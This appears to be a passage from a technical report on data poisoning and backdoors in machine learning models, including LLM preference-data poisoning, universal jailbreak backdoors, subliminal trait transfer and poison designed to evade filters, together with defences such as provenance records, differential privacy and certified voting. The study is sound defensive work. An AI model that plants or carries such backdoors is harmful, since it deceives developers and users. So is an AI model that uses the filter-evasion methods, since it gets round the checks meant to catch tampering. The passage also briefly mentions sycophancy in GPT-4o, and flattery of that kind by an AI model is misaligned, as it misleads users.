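Attacks can succeed more often when the attacker wants one fixed response. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the trigger was the emotional tone of a request rather than a fixed word or phrase. The researchers poisoned 364 of about 36,400 instructions, or 1%, and fine-tuned four models with about 7 billion weights each, using a compressed form of LoRA. The attack succeeded more than 98% of the time. They also attacked a dataset for sorting questions into categories, where 1% was 55 examples.

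Results like these do not reliably hold for other models. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, re-ran representative attacks under common conditions. A backdoor that had transferred almost perfectly from one language to another in earlier work on larger models failed completely in models with 1 to 4 billion weights. They also found that fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken a model's refusal of dangerous requests. A hospital whose model becomes less safe after fine-tuning therefore cannot conclude that someone poisoned the data.

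### How preference labels reach the model

Training on preferences usually begins with a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Developers train it on pairs of answers, assuming that a person prefers answer a to answer b with probability

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

where r is the score. If the scores are 2 and 0, the probability is 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that the choices people actually made become more probable.

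In a second stage, the language model writes new answers and the reward model scores them. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model's weights to make higher-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Researchers call the whole process reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

An annotator can poison the first stage by marking the worse answer as the better one. In the example above, a correct label pushes the gap between the two scores up with a strength of 0.12, which is one minus the predicted probability. A flipped label pushes the gap down with a strength of 0.88. Flipping a label always changes the push by 1, whatever probability the reward model predicts.

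*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) uses this property to analyse flipped labels, but points out that this covers only the first stage. The poisoned scores must still change the language model, and how much they change it depends on the learning algorithm and the penalty. An attacker can therefore corrupt the reward model and still fail to change the chatbot.

### A threshold near 5%

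Rando and Tramèr (2023) saw this happen in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. They trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights using about 42,500 comparisons that the AI company Anthropic had collected to make chatbots less harmful. They wanted a universal backdoor, a trigger that would make the chatbot comply with any harmful request. In the poisoned comparisons, the prompt contained the trigger and the label favoured the more harmful answer.

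The reward model was easy to corrupt. Without poisoning, the smaller reward model scored the safer answer higher in 73% of test pairs, with or without the trigger. When the trigger was present, poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons (about 212) reduced this to 42.5%, and poisoning 5% reduced it to 28.2%. Without the trigger, accuracy after poisoning stayed near 74%.

The chatbots were much harder to corrupt. In the standard setup, the universal backdoor failed at every poisoning rate below 5% (roughly 2,100 comparisons). Rando and Tramèr point out that the attacker cannot write or label the answers in the second stage. They also suggest that RLHF tolerates wrong labels because honest annotators often disagree. Even the 5% figure assumes that nobody checks the labels and that the developer uses the same prompts in both stages.

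At a rate of 3%, the backdoor did work when the second stage went through the data twice, though less well. It also worked when all the poison concerned one harmful topic, but then mostly for requests on that topic. Rando and Tramèr conclude from the first result that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts seen in training, because two passes at 3% contain about 2,550 poisoned prompts, more than one pass at 5%, but had less effect. However, the second pass only repeats the prompts of the first, and the dataset size never changed, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the poisoning rate from that of the number of distinct poisoned examples.

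*Best-of-Venom* (2024) also reports a threshold for an attack that made a model express a chosen opinion about a company or person. In that study, the developers repeatedly trained the language model on whichever of its answers the reward model scored highest. When the reward model favoured the poisoned answers too weakly, every attack failed.

### Training on preferences without a reward model

Many developers now use direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which removes the separate reward model. It scores an answer by how much more likely the model in training is to write it than the original model was:

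r(a) = β log(π(a) / π_ref(a))

Here π(a) and π_ref(a) are the probabilities that the new and original models give to the answer a, and β controls how close the new model stays to the original. DPO puts these scores into the same formula for the probability of a preference, so a flipped label changes the language model directly.

In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) tested DPO on the same Anthropic data. They poisoned either randomly chosen comparisons or those on which a cleanly trained model had favoured the preferred answer by the widest margin. The table gives results for Llama 2 with 7 billion weights after five passes through the data. GPT-4 rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how harmful the answers were when prompts contained the trigger. A clean reward model measured how much worse the trigger made the answers.

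| Poisoning rate | GPT-4 rating, random poison | GPT-4 rating, selected poison | Drop in reward, random poison | Drop in reward, selected poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 | 0.08 | 2.46 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 | 0.36 | 2.95 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 | 3.02 | 5.55 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 | 4.26 | 5.80 |

Pathmanathan and colleagues say that poisoning 0.5% of the data with selected examples has about as much effect as poisoning 4% to 5% at random. The GPT-4 ratings support this, but on the other measure the selected poison is less effective than random poison at 4% and much less effective than random poison at 5%. With random poison, DPO needed rates similar to those in Rando and Tramèr's experiments, so the advantage came mainly from selection. Rando and Tramèr had tried similar selection on their reward models and found little benefit.

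The attacker also needs to know a lot to select the best examples. They must first train a model on the clean comparisons, and the best examples for Llama 2 were almost entirely different from those for Mistral and Gemma, two other models of similar size. The attack was far less efficient without a trigger. Even selected poisoned examples had to make up 25% of the data to match the effect of randomly chosen ones at 50%.

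The choice of model can matter even more. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) trained 22 models with DPO, with 3% of the comparisons poisoned so that a trigger would make the model mention a chosen brand or political subject. The trigger raised the rate of such mentions by an average of 0.7 percentage points in the most resistant model and 81.9 in the most vulnerable. Size did not explain the difference. Between the versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion and 13 billion weights, the increase fell from 66.9 points to 12.0, but between the versions of Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion and 14 billion, it rose from 31.0 points to 78.3.

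Fu and colleagues also found that the effect followed a log-linear curve as the poisoned share grew. That suggests a gradual increase, so the 5% threshold is probably specific to one goal and one training process. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that an attacker who can only add comparisons may need a great many of them, but it also describes attacks from 2026 that flip only a small, carefully chosen set of existing labels.

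### Votes from ordinary users

Most of these attackers can write prompts, choose answers or alter labels in a training set, but a member of the public who uses a chatbot can only ask questions and vote on the replies. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether that is enough to poison a model in *LLM Hypnosis*. Their simulated attacker used prompts that sometimes made the model produce a false statement, and voted for that statement whenever it appeared. The researchers then trained Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion weights, on 2,000 votes, of which 10% were poisoned.

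The effect was strong on multiple-choice questions. The model chose false statements about imaginary animals 65% of the time, up from 5%, and fake financial news 80.7% of the time, up from 34%. With only 100 poisoned votes among 10,000 honest ones, it still chose the fake news 73% of the time. This agrees with other evidence that an attack's success can depend more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share.

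When the model had to write its own answers, the false statements mostly disappeared. Even when 5,000 of the 10,000 votes were poisoned, they appeared in only 16% of answers. Insecure programming was the exception. After 200 poisoned votes, the model left out a standard security check in 60% of its open-ended solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that an attacker can more easily reinforce a tendency the model already has than override facts it has learned.

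The main results come from a method that learns from single up or down votes. The researchers describe the results with DPO as comparable, but the DPO figures are much smaller, at about 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones. Commercial providers may also have safeguards that the researchers could not test.

Feedback has changed a commercial chatbot in an undesirable way without any poisoning attack. Hillel and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 account of sycophancy in GPT-4o, a tendency to flatter and agree with users, as a risk of learning from feedback.

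### Examples in the prompt

Because a poisoned example in the prompt leaves the weights unchanged, Li and colleagues exclude attacks of this kind from their survey of fine-tuning.

The harm ends when someone deletes the poisoned letter, but that may take a long time. A hospital that reuses one prompt for every patient will send the letter to the model with every report until someone edits the prompt. A person can read three example letters in a few minutes, which offers some protection. That protection is lost if software picks the examples from a large archive, because a poisoned letter may then appear only for certain patients.

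The damage from a wrong example should depend on how much the examples overlap. Suppose the model is choosing between two interpretations of a task, has no initial preference, and treats each example as 90% reliable. Each example then multiplies the odds of the interpretation it supports by nine, so a single wrong example cancels out one of the correct ones.

| Examples in the prompt, one of them wrong | Probability given to the correct reading |
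|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 90% |
| 5 | 99.9% |

Knowledge from pretraining also helps. If the model starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the correct reading, a single wrong example lowers its confidence only to about 92%. Extra examples do not help if each one covers a different kind of case. If the only letter about a rare condition is wrong, the model has no other guide to that condition, however many letters cover common ones.

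Real language models do not follow this calculation exactly, so researchers have to measure the accuracy lost to a bad example for each model and task. A fair test would compare the poisoned prompt with an all-clean prompt and with one that omits the bad example. Without the second comparison, the loss of a useful example could look like damage from poison.

Clean examples in the prompt do not reliably cancel poison in the weights. Wan and colleagues gave their models a description of the task and two clean examples with every question, and the backdoors still worked. Poison can also move from a prompt into the weights if a provider later trains on the conversation, the route Hillel and colleagues exploited.

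### When another model writes the examples

A hospital with 20 good letters can ask a large language model to write 5,000 synthetic ones. Training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) is called distillation. The teacher can supply examples of almost anything for very little money, but whoever controls it can influence every example it writes.

An attacker may not need to touch the hospital's data. Sun and colleagues cite experiments by Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), who planted a bias in a teacher model with as few as 25 poisoned examples. The bias grew stronger as it passed to student models through distillation, but it did not appear on other tasks. A later study by the same group found that harmful patterns in a teacher's written reasoning can transfer to unrelated subjects.

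Distillation can amplify poison. If 25 poisoned examples teach a model to recommend a certain private clinic in 40% of its letters, and the hospital asks that model for 5,000 letters, about 2,000 will contain the recommendation. The student then sees 80 times as many poisoned examples as the teacher did, and they make up 40% of its training set. Someone who reads a few dozen letters could notice the clinic's name, but a slight change in tone or emphasis would be harder to spot.

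### Traits that the examples do not show

Reading the letters would not help if the trait were invisible in them. Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model can learn a trait from data that does not visibly contain it, which they called subliminal learning. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on these lists, which did not mention cats, sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal and made cat puns.

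Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights. Other researchers reproduced it in a small Gemma model.

The usual explanation requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights, or nearly the same. Suppose both start at θ and the teacher's trait amounts to a small shift δ in its weights. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jδ, where J is a table of how each output changes with each weight. One training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's moves the student's weights by

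ηJᵀJδ

where η is the learning rate. To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, multiply the step by δ:

δᵀ(ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖²

This is never negative, whatever the input. Training on number lists can therefore move the student towards the teacher's weights, and the student may acquire some of the teacher's fondness for cats. If the student started from different weights, its table J would differ from the teacher's, and nothing would make its step line up with δ.

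The calculation covers one small step and does not predict how much of the trait the student will pick up. It also applies only loosely to the cat experiment, where the teacher's trait came from a prompt instead of a change in weights. It does suggest, as a precaution, taking synthetic examples from a different family of models than the one the hospital plans to train. That should weaken the hidden channel, but it would not stop a student from learning a bias visible in the text.

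Researchers disagree about how general subliminal learning is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA. If that is right, training all the weights would offer some protection. That would fit the low success rate of poisoning under full fine-tuning in *PoisonForge*, although the poison there was visible and the learning rates differed. OpenAI does not say how it fine-tunes models for customers, so outsiders cannot check whether the results on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 depended on LoRA.

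An attacker could also use hidden traits to plant a backdoor, as Clarke and colleagues did with their number lists.

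## Screening examples and limiting their influence in training

Two radiologists can independently check every label in a set of 25 scans in a few hours. If each notices a wrong label 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it 1% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because an ambiguous scan is likely to mislead both.

This check should catch most dirty-label poison and visible triggers. It will usually miss clean-label poison, such as the examples used in the support-set attack by Liu and colleagues. A second reader adds little in these cases because the labels are correct. Reading the scans also reveals nothing about the encoder.

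### Recording where the data came from

If the hospital records the source of every scan, it can remove all the scans that came from a website when it learns that someone tampered with the site, even if each image looks normal.

*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, recommends keeping these records in a signed ledger that allows additions but no unrecorded edits. Anyone who revises the data should sign the new version. The guidance also recommends storing a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

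Many large image collections are only lists of web addresses, so someone who buys an expired address can replace the images stored there. According to the guidance, an attacker could spend as little as $60 to buy enough addresses to poison one such collection. Including hashes in the list helps against this attack because the replaced images will not match them.

However, a hash check cannot detect poison that was already in the data when the curator computed the hash. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, guidance that the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) also published, warns that these checks only compare a file with what its source released. For example, Wikipedia publishes snapshots at known times, so attackers could edit pages just before a snapshot, and the altered snapshot would pass its hash check. NSA cites an analysis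 in which attackers could have poisoned up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

Under the NSA guidance, developers of pretrained models should certify that their training data contained no known compromised data, but this doesn't cover poison that nobody has found. For images and captions collected from the web, the guidance suggests accepting a pair only if it appears on many sites. A hospital looking for rare conditions may then have to reject the only available image of one because it appears on a single site.

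### Automatic filters

Reviewing 50,000 scans by hand is impractical, so developers of large datasets use programs to look for suspicious examples. Three common methods use the features an encoder produces.

- Distance from the class average. The filter discards the examples furthest from the average of their own class.
- Nearest neighbours. The filter discards an example if most of the examples closest to it have a different label, or if it has no close neighbours.
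- Spectral signatures, a method that Tran and colleagues published in 2018. The filter finds the direction v in which the features of a class vary most, and scores each example by (vᵀ(f(x) − μ))², where μ is the class average. It discards the highest scores.

The third method relies on poisoned examples shifting in the same direction. Suppose a trigger moves 250 of the 5,000 images in a class by 10 units, and clean images have a variance of 1 in every direction. The variance in the trigger's direction is then about 5.75, so that direction stands out.

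*Preventing Unauthorized Use of Proprietary Data* (2021) notes that many such defences assume that poisoned examples are few and have unusual features. These defences work best when the attack adds the same patch to every image, or when the defender has a large trusted dataset for training an encoder.

### Why filters struggle with five scans per class

A filter has to estimate what is normal from data that may contain poisoned examples. Suppose four scans of a condition measure 0 and a poisoned one measures 10. The average is 2 and the standard deviation is about 4.5, so the poisoned scan is only 1.79 standard deviations from the average. Raising its measurement to 1,000 does not change this figure, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to its distance from the average.

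No example in a class of n can be more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from the class average. A filter that discards anything beyond three standard deviations therefore cannot discard any scan from a class of fewer than 11 scans.

When more scans are poisoned, the filter can remove the wrong ones. If three of the five measure 10, the average is 6, and the two clean scans are further from it than the poisoned ones. Using the median instead of the average would help when one or two scans are poisoned, but not when three are.

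Filters that account for how features vary together are even less reliable. For 500 features, they need to estimate a covariance matrix with 125,250 distinct entries, but five scans can differ from their average in at most four independent directions. If the filter rescales those directions to have equal spread, all five scans end up exactly the same distance from the average, so the filter can't rank them.

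A neighbour filter that keeps a scan only if most of its nine nearest neighbours share its label would discard the whole dataset. Each scan has only four others in its class, so it can't have the five matching neighbours it needs.

False alarms are also a problem. Suppose a filter flags 90% of poisoned scans and 10% of honest ones, and one in 20 datasets like the hospital's contains a single poisoned scan. The filter will flag, on average, about 55 honest scans for every poisoned one. Some of those honest scans will be unusual cases of a rare condition, and Feldman and Zhang's work suggests that a model may need such examples. The hospital should therefore have a radiologist look again at a flagged scan before deciding whether to discard it.

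### Attacks built to pass the filters

Even when the training set has thousands of examples, an attacker who plans for the filters can get past them. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested five filters, including ones based on class averages, neighbours and the main directions of variation. To lower overall accuracy, the attacker added poisoned examples equal to 3% of the clean data. The defender then discarded 5% of each class and trained a linear classifier on the rest.

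| Task | Clean training examples | Poisoned examples added | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting spam emails | 4,137 | about 124 | 3% | 24% |
| Judging film reviews | 25,000 | 750 | 12% | 29% |

Earlier attacks, which did not try to evade the filters, failed against them. The new attacks succeeded partly by placing poisoned examples close together. One of the filters measured the distance to an example's fifth-nearest neighbour, which is small in a tight cluster. Koh and colleagues proved that, for the two-class linear models they studied, an attacker loses no power by using copies of only two distinct poisoned examples. Without the clustering and one other refinement, the attack could not raise the error on emails above 11% against two of the filters.

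A small cluster barely moves a class average, so the attacks also restricted the poison to positions that the average-based filters would accept.

The attacker in these tests knew the clean training data, the training method and the test set. The strongest attack on the emails raised the error to 23.7%, and still raised it to 19.0% when the attacker did not know the test set. The attacks were less effective on the photographs of dogs and fish and on a pair of handwritten digits.

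A person might have noticed some of this poison, because Koh and colleagues did not require its labels to look correct. They also point out that clean-label poison can fool a person and still be a statistical outlier. Human review and automatic filters can therefore catch different attacks, and 25 scans are few enough for the hospital to use both.

Other attacks produce poison that looks normal to both. In *Witches' Brew* (2020), the clean-label attack on networks trained from scratch, poisoned images had much the same distribution of features as clean ones, and filters did little better than random guessing. When the poison is in unlabelled data, a defender can instead watch how pseudo-labels change during training, but Carlini tested this only on attacks that pass a label along a chain.

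### Capping each example's influence

A defender who cannot find the poison can still limit what it does. One way is to clip each example's gradient. If the gradient g is longer than a limit C, the training program shortens it:

g × min(1, C/‖g‖)

If clean scans have gradients of length 1 and a poisoned scan has one of length 10, clipping gradients to a maximum length C of 1 reduces the poisoned scan's influence from ten times that of a clean scan to the same as that of a clean scan.

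The program then adds random noise to the sum of the clipped gradients to hide what remains of any one example's effect. Developers designed this method, called DP-SGD, to protect the privacy of people in the training data. According to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), Hong and colleagues found that poisoned examples tend to produce gradients that are longer than those of clean examples and point in different directions. Clipping reduces the difference in length, and the noise partly hides the difference in direction.

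Clipping and noise together can provide differential privacy, which limits how much one example can change the probability of any result. In its strict form, training has ε-differential privacy if

Pr[model from D is in O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[model from D′ is in O]

for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one example, and every set O of possible models. The probabilities come from the randomness in training. Here ε measures the strength of the protection, with smaller values giving more, and has nothing to do with the error rate ε in Kearns and Li's limit.

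To apply this to poisoning, let O be all the models that misdiagnose a chosen patient, and let P₀ be the probability of getting one from clean data. Now replace the scans one at a time. After the first replacement, the probability is at most e^ε P₀. After the second, it is at most e^ε times that, or e^(2ε) P₀. After k replacements,

P_k ≤ e^(kε) P₀

which is the group-privacy bound. The same argument applied to correct diagnoses shows that their probability is at least e^(−kε)(1 − P₀). The table combines the two limits for a patient whom the clean model would misdiagnose 1% of the time.

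| ε | Highest possible misdiagnosis rate, 1 altered scan | 2 altered scans | 5 altered scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 2.7% | 12.2% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 7.4% | over 99% |
| 8 | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, proved a more general version for any goal an attacker can express as an average score over the randomness in training. It implies that raising the chance of a bad result by a factor of τ takes at least (ln τ)/ε altered examples. Raising that chance from 1% to 50% takes at least four altered examples when ε is 1, and 40 when ε is 0.1.

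The simulated attacks did less damage than the bound allows, but still succeeded when the attacker altered enough examples. The bound holds even if the attacker knows the whole training set and the method, provided the attacker cannot predict the noise.

DP-SGD satisfies a weaker definition, which adds a small constant δ to the right-hand side of the inequality. The δ terms accumulate with each replacement, and the bound becomes

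P_k ≤ e^(kε) P₀ + δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

With δ at one in 100,000, ε at 1 and two altered scans, the extra term is less than 0.004 percentage points.

### What the cap costs when data is scarce

A limit on the influence of poisoned scans also limits what a model can learn from honest ones. Suppose the hospital wants the classifier to learn from five scans that a certain appearance means condition A, and to get this right 90% of the time. If the same five scans carried the label B, it should answer B 90% of the time, and so answer A at most 10% of the time. The two datasets differ in five labels, so

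0.9 ≤ e^(5ε) × 0.1

and ε must be at least (ln 9)/5, or about 0.44. No training method can learn this reliably from five scans with stricter privacy. At ε = 0.44, the bound allows one altered scan to raise the error from 10% to about 16%, and three to raise it to about 37%. With 500 scans of the condition instead of five, ε could be as low as 0.0044, and altering three scans would make almost no difference.

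In practice, DP-SGD needs a much larger ε than this minimum because of the noise it adds. Suppose each training step uses all n examples, and the noise added to each weight has a standard deviation equal to the clipping limit C. For the hospital's 2,500 weights, the total noise has a typical length of √2,500 × C, or 50C. This is divided by n to get the average gradient, so with 25 scans the noise has length 2C. The average of the clipped gradients can be no longer than C. With 2,500 scans, the noise would be only 0.02C. Taking more steps averages out some of the noise, but each step weakens the privacy guarantee.

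*On the Efficacy of Differentially Private Few-shot Image Classification* (2023) measured how differentially private training affects the accuracy of pretrained image classifiers. Accuracy was poor with ten or fewer examples per class. About 100 per class brought it close to normal on tasks similar to the pretraining data. On house numbers, however, 100 per class gave an accuracy of just over 20% at ε = 2. To match ordinary training, the private classifiers needed about four to eight times as many examples at ε = 8, and 20 to 35 times as many at ε = 1. If those ratios held for the hospital, it would need 20 to 40 scans of each condition at ε = 8 and 100 to 175 at ε = 1.

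At ε = 8, the bound allows one altered example to multiply the probability of a bad result by nearly 3,000, so it gives no useful guarantee. Clipping and noise may still help in practice, but the evidence is discouraging. In *Witches' Brew*, the noise needed to reduce the attack's success rate below 15% also lowered accuracy on small photographs by more than 20 percentage points. *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023) describes early tests in which DP-SGD gave some protection against particular poisoning attacks but did not look promising against backdoors. It also cites Jagielski and Oprea's claim that differential privacy alone is no defence against poisoning.

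Privacy during fine-tuning also does nothing about a compromised encoder, because it limits only the influence of the 25 scans.

### Augmentation, regularisation and fewer weights

Augmentation means training on altered copies of each image, such as random crops or blends of two images. Clean-label attacks often depend on precise pixel values, which these alterations change. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* reports that Borgnia and colleagues found augmentations that protected strongly against poisoning and backdoors without lowering accuracy. Augmentation is therefore more attractive than heavy noise for a small dataset, but Shejwalkar and colleagues showed with their grid trigger that it does not stop every attack. The choice of alterations is also limited for medical images, since a crop could remove the abnormality that justifies the label.

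In their spam experiments, Koh and colleagues found that stronger regularisation generally led to a higher error rate after poisoning when the defender used the filter based on distance from the class average. This is unexpected, because regularisation lowers the leverage of each example and so should weaken poison. Koh and colleagues suggest that a strongly regularised model cannot fit both the poisoned and the clean examples, so it makes more mistakes on the clean ones.

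They contrast this with a 2019 study by Demontis and colleagues, in which poisoning worked better against models with less regularisation. That study used no filters and had few training examples relative to the number of features, such as 500 images of handwritten digits. The hospital's 25 scans with 500 features are closer to those conditions, so regularisation is more likely to help the hospital. Experiments by Cinà and colleagues suggest that regularisation also helps against backdoors.

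Training fewer weights has a similar effect. If the hospital reduces its 500 features to five and fits a separate linear regression for each condition, each regression has six parameters, including the intercept, and the average leverage falls from 1 to 6/25, or 0.24. The hospital must choose the five features without using the suspect labels, or the poison can influence that choice. In larger models, training fewer weights does not guarantee protection, as the LoRA results in *PoisonForge* showed.

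### Rewriting the training text

Another defence for text is to have a language model rewrite every example before training, which may remove the trigger, the harmful content or both. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) tested a version that shows the model examples of safe text. For each training example, their program finds the three most similar texts in a trusted collection and gives them to the model with an instruction to remove anything harmful.

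They tested it on four language models with 1 to 8 billion weights and five known backdoors, each of which made a model comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The fine-tuning sets had 800 examples, half of them poisoned. The table shows how often the models did not refuse requests containing the trigger, averaged over the five backdoors and four models.

| Defence | Attack success rate |
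|---|---|
| None | 74.6% |
| Rewriting with safe examples | 30.7% |
| Same instruction without safe examples | 40.2% |
| Simple paraphrasing | 41.0% |
| CleanGen, which filters the finished model's output | 49.0% |
| CROW, which changes the training method | 68.6% |

Rewriting with safe examples had the lowest average, but CleanGen did slightly better on one model, at 14.7% against 16.5%. Halloran and Bhatt do not report how often unpoisoned models failed to refuse the same requests, so the backdoors may not have caused all of the remaining 30.7%.

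A second experiment, which had such a baseline, used 5,000 examples, of which 2% were harmful and had no trigger. Before fine-tuning, the four models complied with an average of 13.1% of harmful requests on a standard test. After training on the poisoned data, they complied with 69.1%. Rewriting reduced this to 31.1%, but only to 59.8% without the safe examples.

Rewriting also took little extra time. In one test, preparing, training and testing took 6.5 minutes in total, compared with 4.7 without rewriting. In a separate test on an ordinary instruction dataset, rewriting with safe examples did not lower any model's average score across seven general benchmarks.

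Halloran and Bhatt also offer a proof that adding safe examples makes the rewritten text more likely to be harmless. They assume that seeing those examples shifts the rewriting model towards harmless text, which is most of what they set out to prove, and they do not quantify the effect.

The method needs a trusted collection of safe text and a trusted rewriting model. Halloran and Bhatt did not test attackers who design poison to survive rewriting. All the poison in their experiments taught models to comply with harmful requests, which a rewriting model can recognise as harmful. A letter that recommends a particular private clinic looks harmless, so a rewriting model might leave the recommendation in place. The rewriting model could also introduce medical errors into a patient letter that the general benchmarks would not reveal. A hospital with 20 letters would do better to have a doctor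 read them.

Li and colleagues found in 2026 that defences applied at one stage of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks at other stages. For example, rewriting the training text cannot remove a backdoor that was in the model before fine-tuning.

### Harm that appears only in combination

Some poison cannot be recognised by examining one example at a time. For example, a contributor with many genuine scans could choose which ones to send so that the corner marker appears on all five scans of condition A and on no others. Every scan would be authentic, with the correct label and an accurately recorded source, but the way they were selected would cause harm.

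The hospital could find this pattern by comparing every visible feature with the labels across the whole dataset. If five of the 25 scans have a marker for reasons unrelated to the diagnosis, the chance that all five show the same condition is 1 in 10,626. But a program that checks 10,000 unrelated features, each present in five scans, would find about one such match by chance on average. With so few scans, the hospital cannot easily distinguish an attack from a coincidence unless it already suspects the marker.

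Combinations of examples are also a problem for defences that measure each example's effect separately. Muhamed and colleagues found that the most harmful set need not consist of the most harmful individual examples. In the homeopathic learning experiments by Clarke and colleagues, clean data brought out the backdoor. This result also counts against one of the NSA guidance's suggestions, to add clean data until it outnumbers the poison and the model "forgets" it.

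A small dataset makes it possible to test some combinations of examples directly. The hospital has 25 scans, which form 300 pairs, and could retrain its small classifier without each pair in turn to see which diagnoses change. The same test on 5,000 synthetic letters would require fine-tuning a language model about 12.5 million times. A changed diagnosis would not prove that the removed scans were poisoned, because removing two of the five honest scans of a rare condition could also change a diagnosis.

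## Voting defences that come with a guarantee

Filters and capped gradients may fail to stop the next attack. But a certified defence comes with a proof that a prediction cannot change if an attacker alters at most a stated number of training examples. Most certified defences train many models on separate parts of the data and have them vote, so each poisoned example can influence only a few votes.

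### One model per group

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, described the standard method, known as DPA. It has three steps.

1. A hash function turns each training example into a number, which determines which of k groups the example joins. For images, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values and took the remainder after dividing by k.
2. A separate model trains on each group and never sees the others.
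3. All k models vote on a new input, and the answer with the most votes wins.

The hash must depend only on the example itself. If the hospital assigned its scans to groups in turn, inserting one scan near the start would push every later scan into a different group and could change every model. Training must also be repeatable, so that a model changes only if its group does. Levine and Feizi therefore sorted the examples in each group and fixed the random seed.

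The guarantee holds because inserting or removing one example changes only one group, and so at most one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the leading answer to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. Suppose 35 of 50 models vote for condition A, ten for B and five for other conditions. A leads by 25, and after 12 changes it still leads by at least one. A 13th change could put B ahead by 23 to 22. In general, a lead of v votes survives v/2 changes, rounded down, or one fewer if v is even and ties go to the runner-up.

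Altering a scan counts as two changes, because it removes the old version from one group and may insert the new one into another. A tolerance of 12 changes therefore covers 12 inserted scans but only six altered ones.

The proof holds for any kind of poison, even if the attacker knows the data, the hash and the training method. It also holds if the data is already poisoned when the hospital counts the votes. A lead of 25 means that every dataset within 12 changes of the current one gives the same diagnosis. If the attacker made no more than 12 changes, that includes the original clean dataset.

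### More voters or better voters

With k models, no lead can exceed k votes, so no guarantee can exceed k/2 changes. Using more groups raises this limit but leaves each model with fewer examples. The table shows this trade-off in Levine and Feizi's tests. The last column gives the number of changes at which half the test images still had a correct and guaranteed answer.

| Dataset | Models | Examples per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
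|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 50 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 20 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50 | 1,000 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 250 | 200 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 1,000 | 50 | 23% | 45% | none |
| Traffic signs | 50 | about 780 | 74% | 89% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | about 390 | 36% | 56% | 4 |

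Digits are easy enough that a model can learn something useful from 20 images, so adding voters increased the tolerance. On photographs and traffic signs, adding voters reduced both the accuracy and the tolerance. The best result on photographs covers only nine changes in 50,000 examples, at an accuracy of 70%. FixMatch was more accurate on the same photographs with 40 labels, but it has no guarantee.

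Scarce labels make the problem much worse. Dividing 50,000 labelled examples into 50 groups leaves 1,000 for each model, but dividing 100 leaves only two. A network trained from scratch on two images would be useless, so the models need a pretrained encoder.

As a best case, suppose the hospital has a perfect encoder and 100 labelled scans, spread evenly over the five conditions. Each model recognises a patient's condition if its group of scans includes that condition, and otherwise picks one of the other four at random. The table gives the average number of votes. The number of changes the vote can tolerate is roughly half the lead.

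| Models | Scans per model | Votes for the right answer | Votes for each wrong answer | Half the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 8.9 | 0.3 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 5 | 13.4 | 1.6 | 5.9 |
| 50 | 2 | 18.0 | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 1 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 0.0 |

Of these options, 20 models with five scans each tolerate the most poison. In practice, one wrong answer will usually get more votes than the other wrong answers by chance, which lowers the tolerance a little.

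With only 25 scans split among five models, the hash would leave a given model without any scan of the patient's condition about a third of the time. If the attacker can alter scans but not add or remove them, the hospital can instead give each model one scan of every condition. Each altered scan then affects only one model, so two altered scans cannot overturn a unanimous vote.

### Getting more from each label

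If each model needs fewer examples, the defender can train more models without losing accuracy. Wang and colleagues did this by training DPA's models on altered copies of images, which roughly doubled the tolerance to poisoning on CIFAR-10. On traffic signs, the models needed only a quarter to a third of the data, and the tolerance more than tripled at similar accuracy. However, these models also trained for longer than the comparison models, with smaller batches and a lower learning rate, so the altered images may not explain the whole gain.

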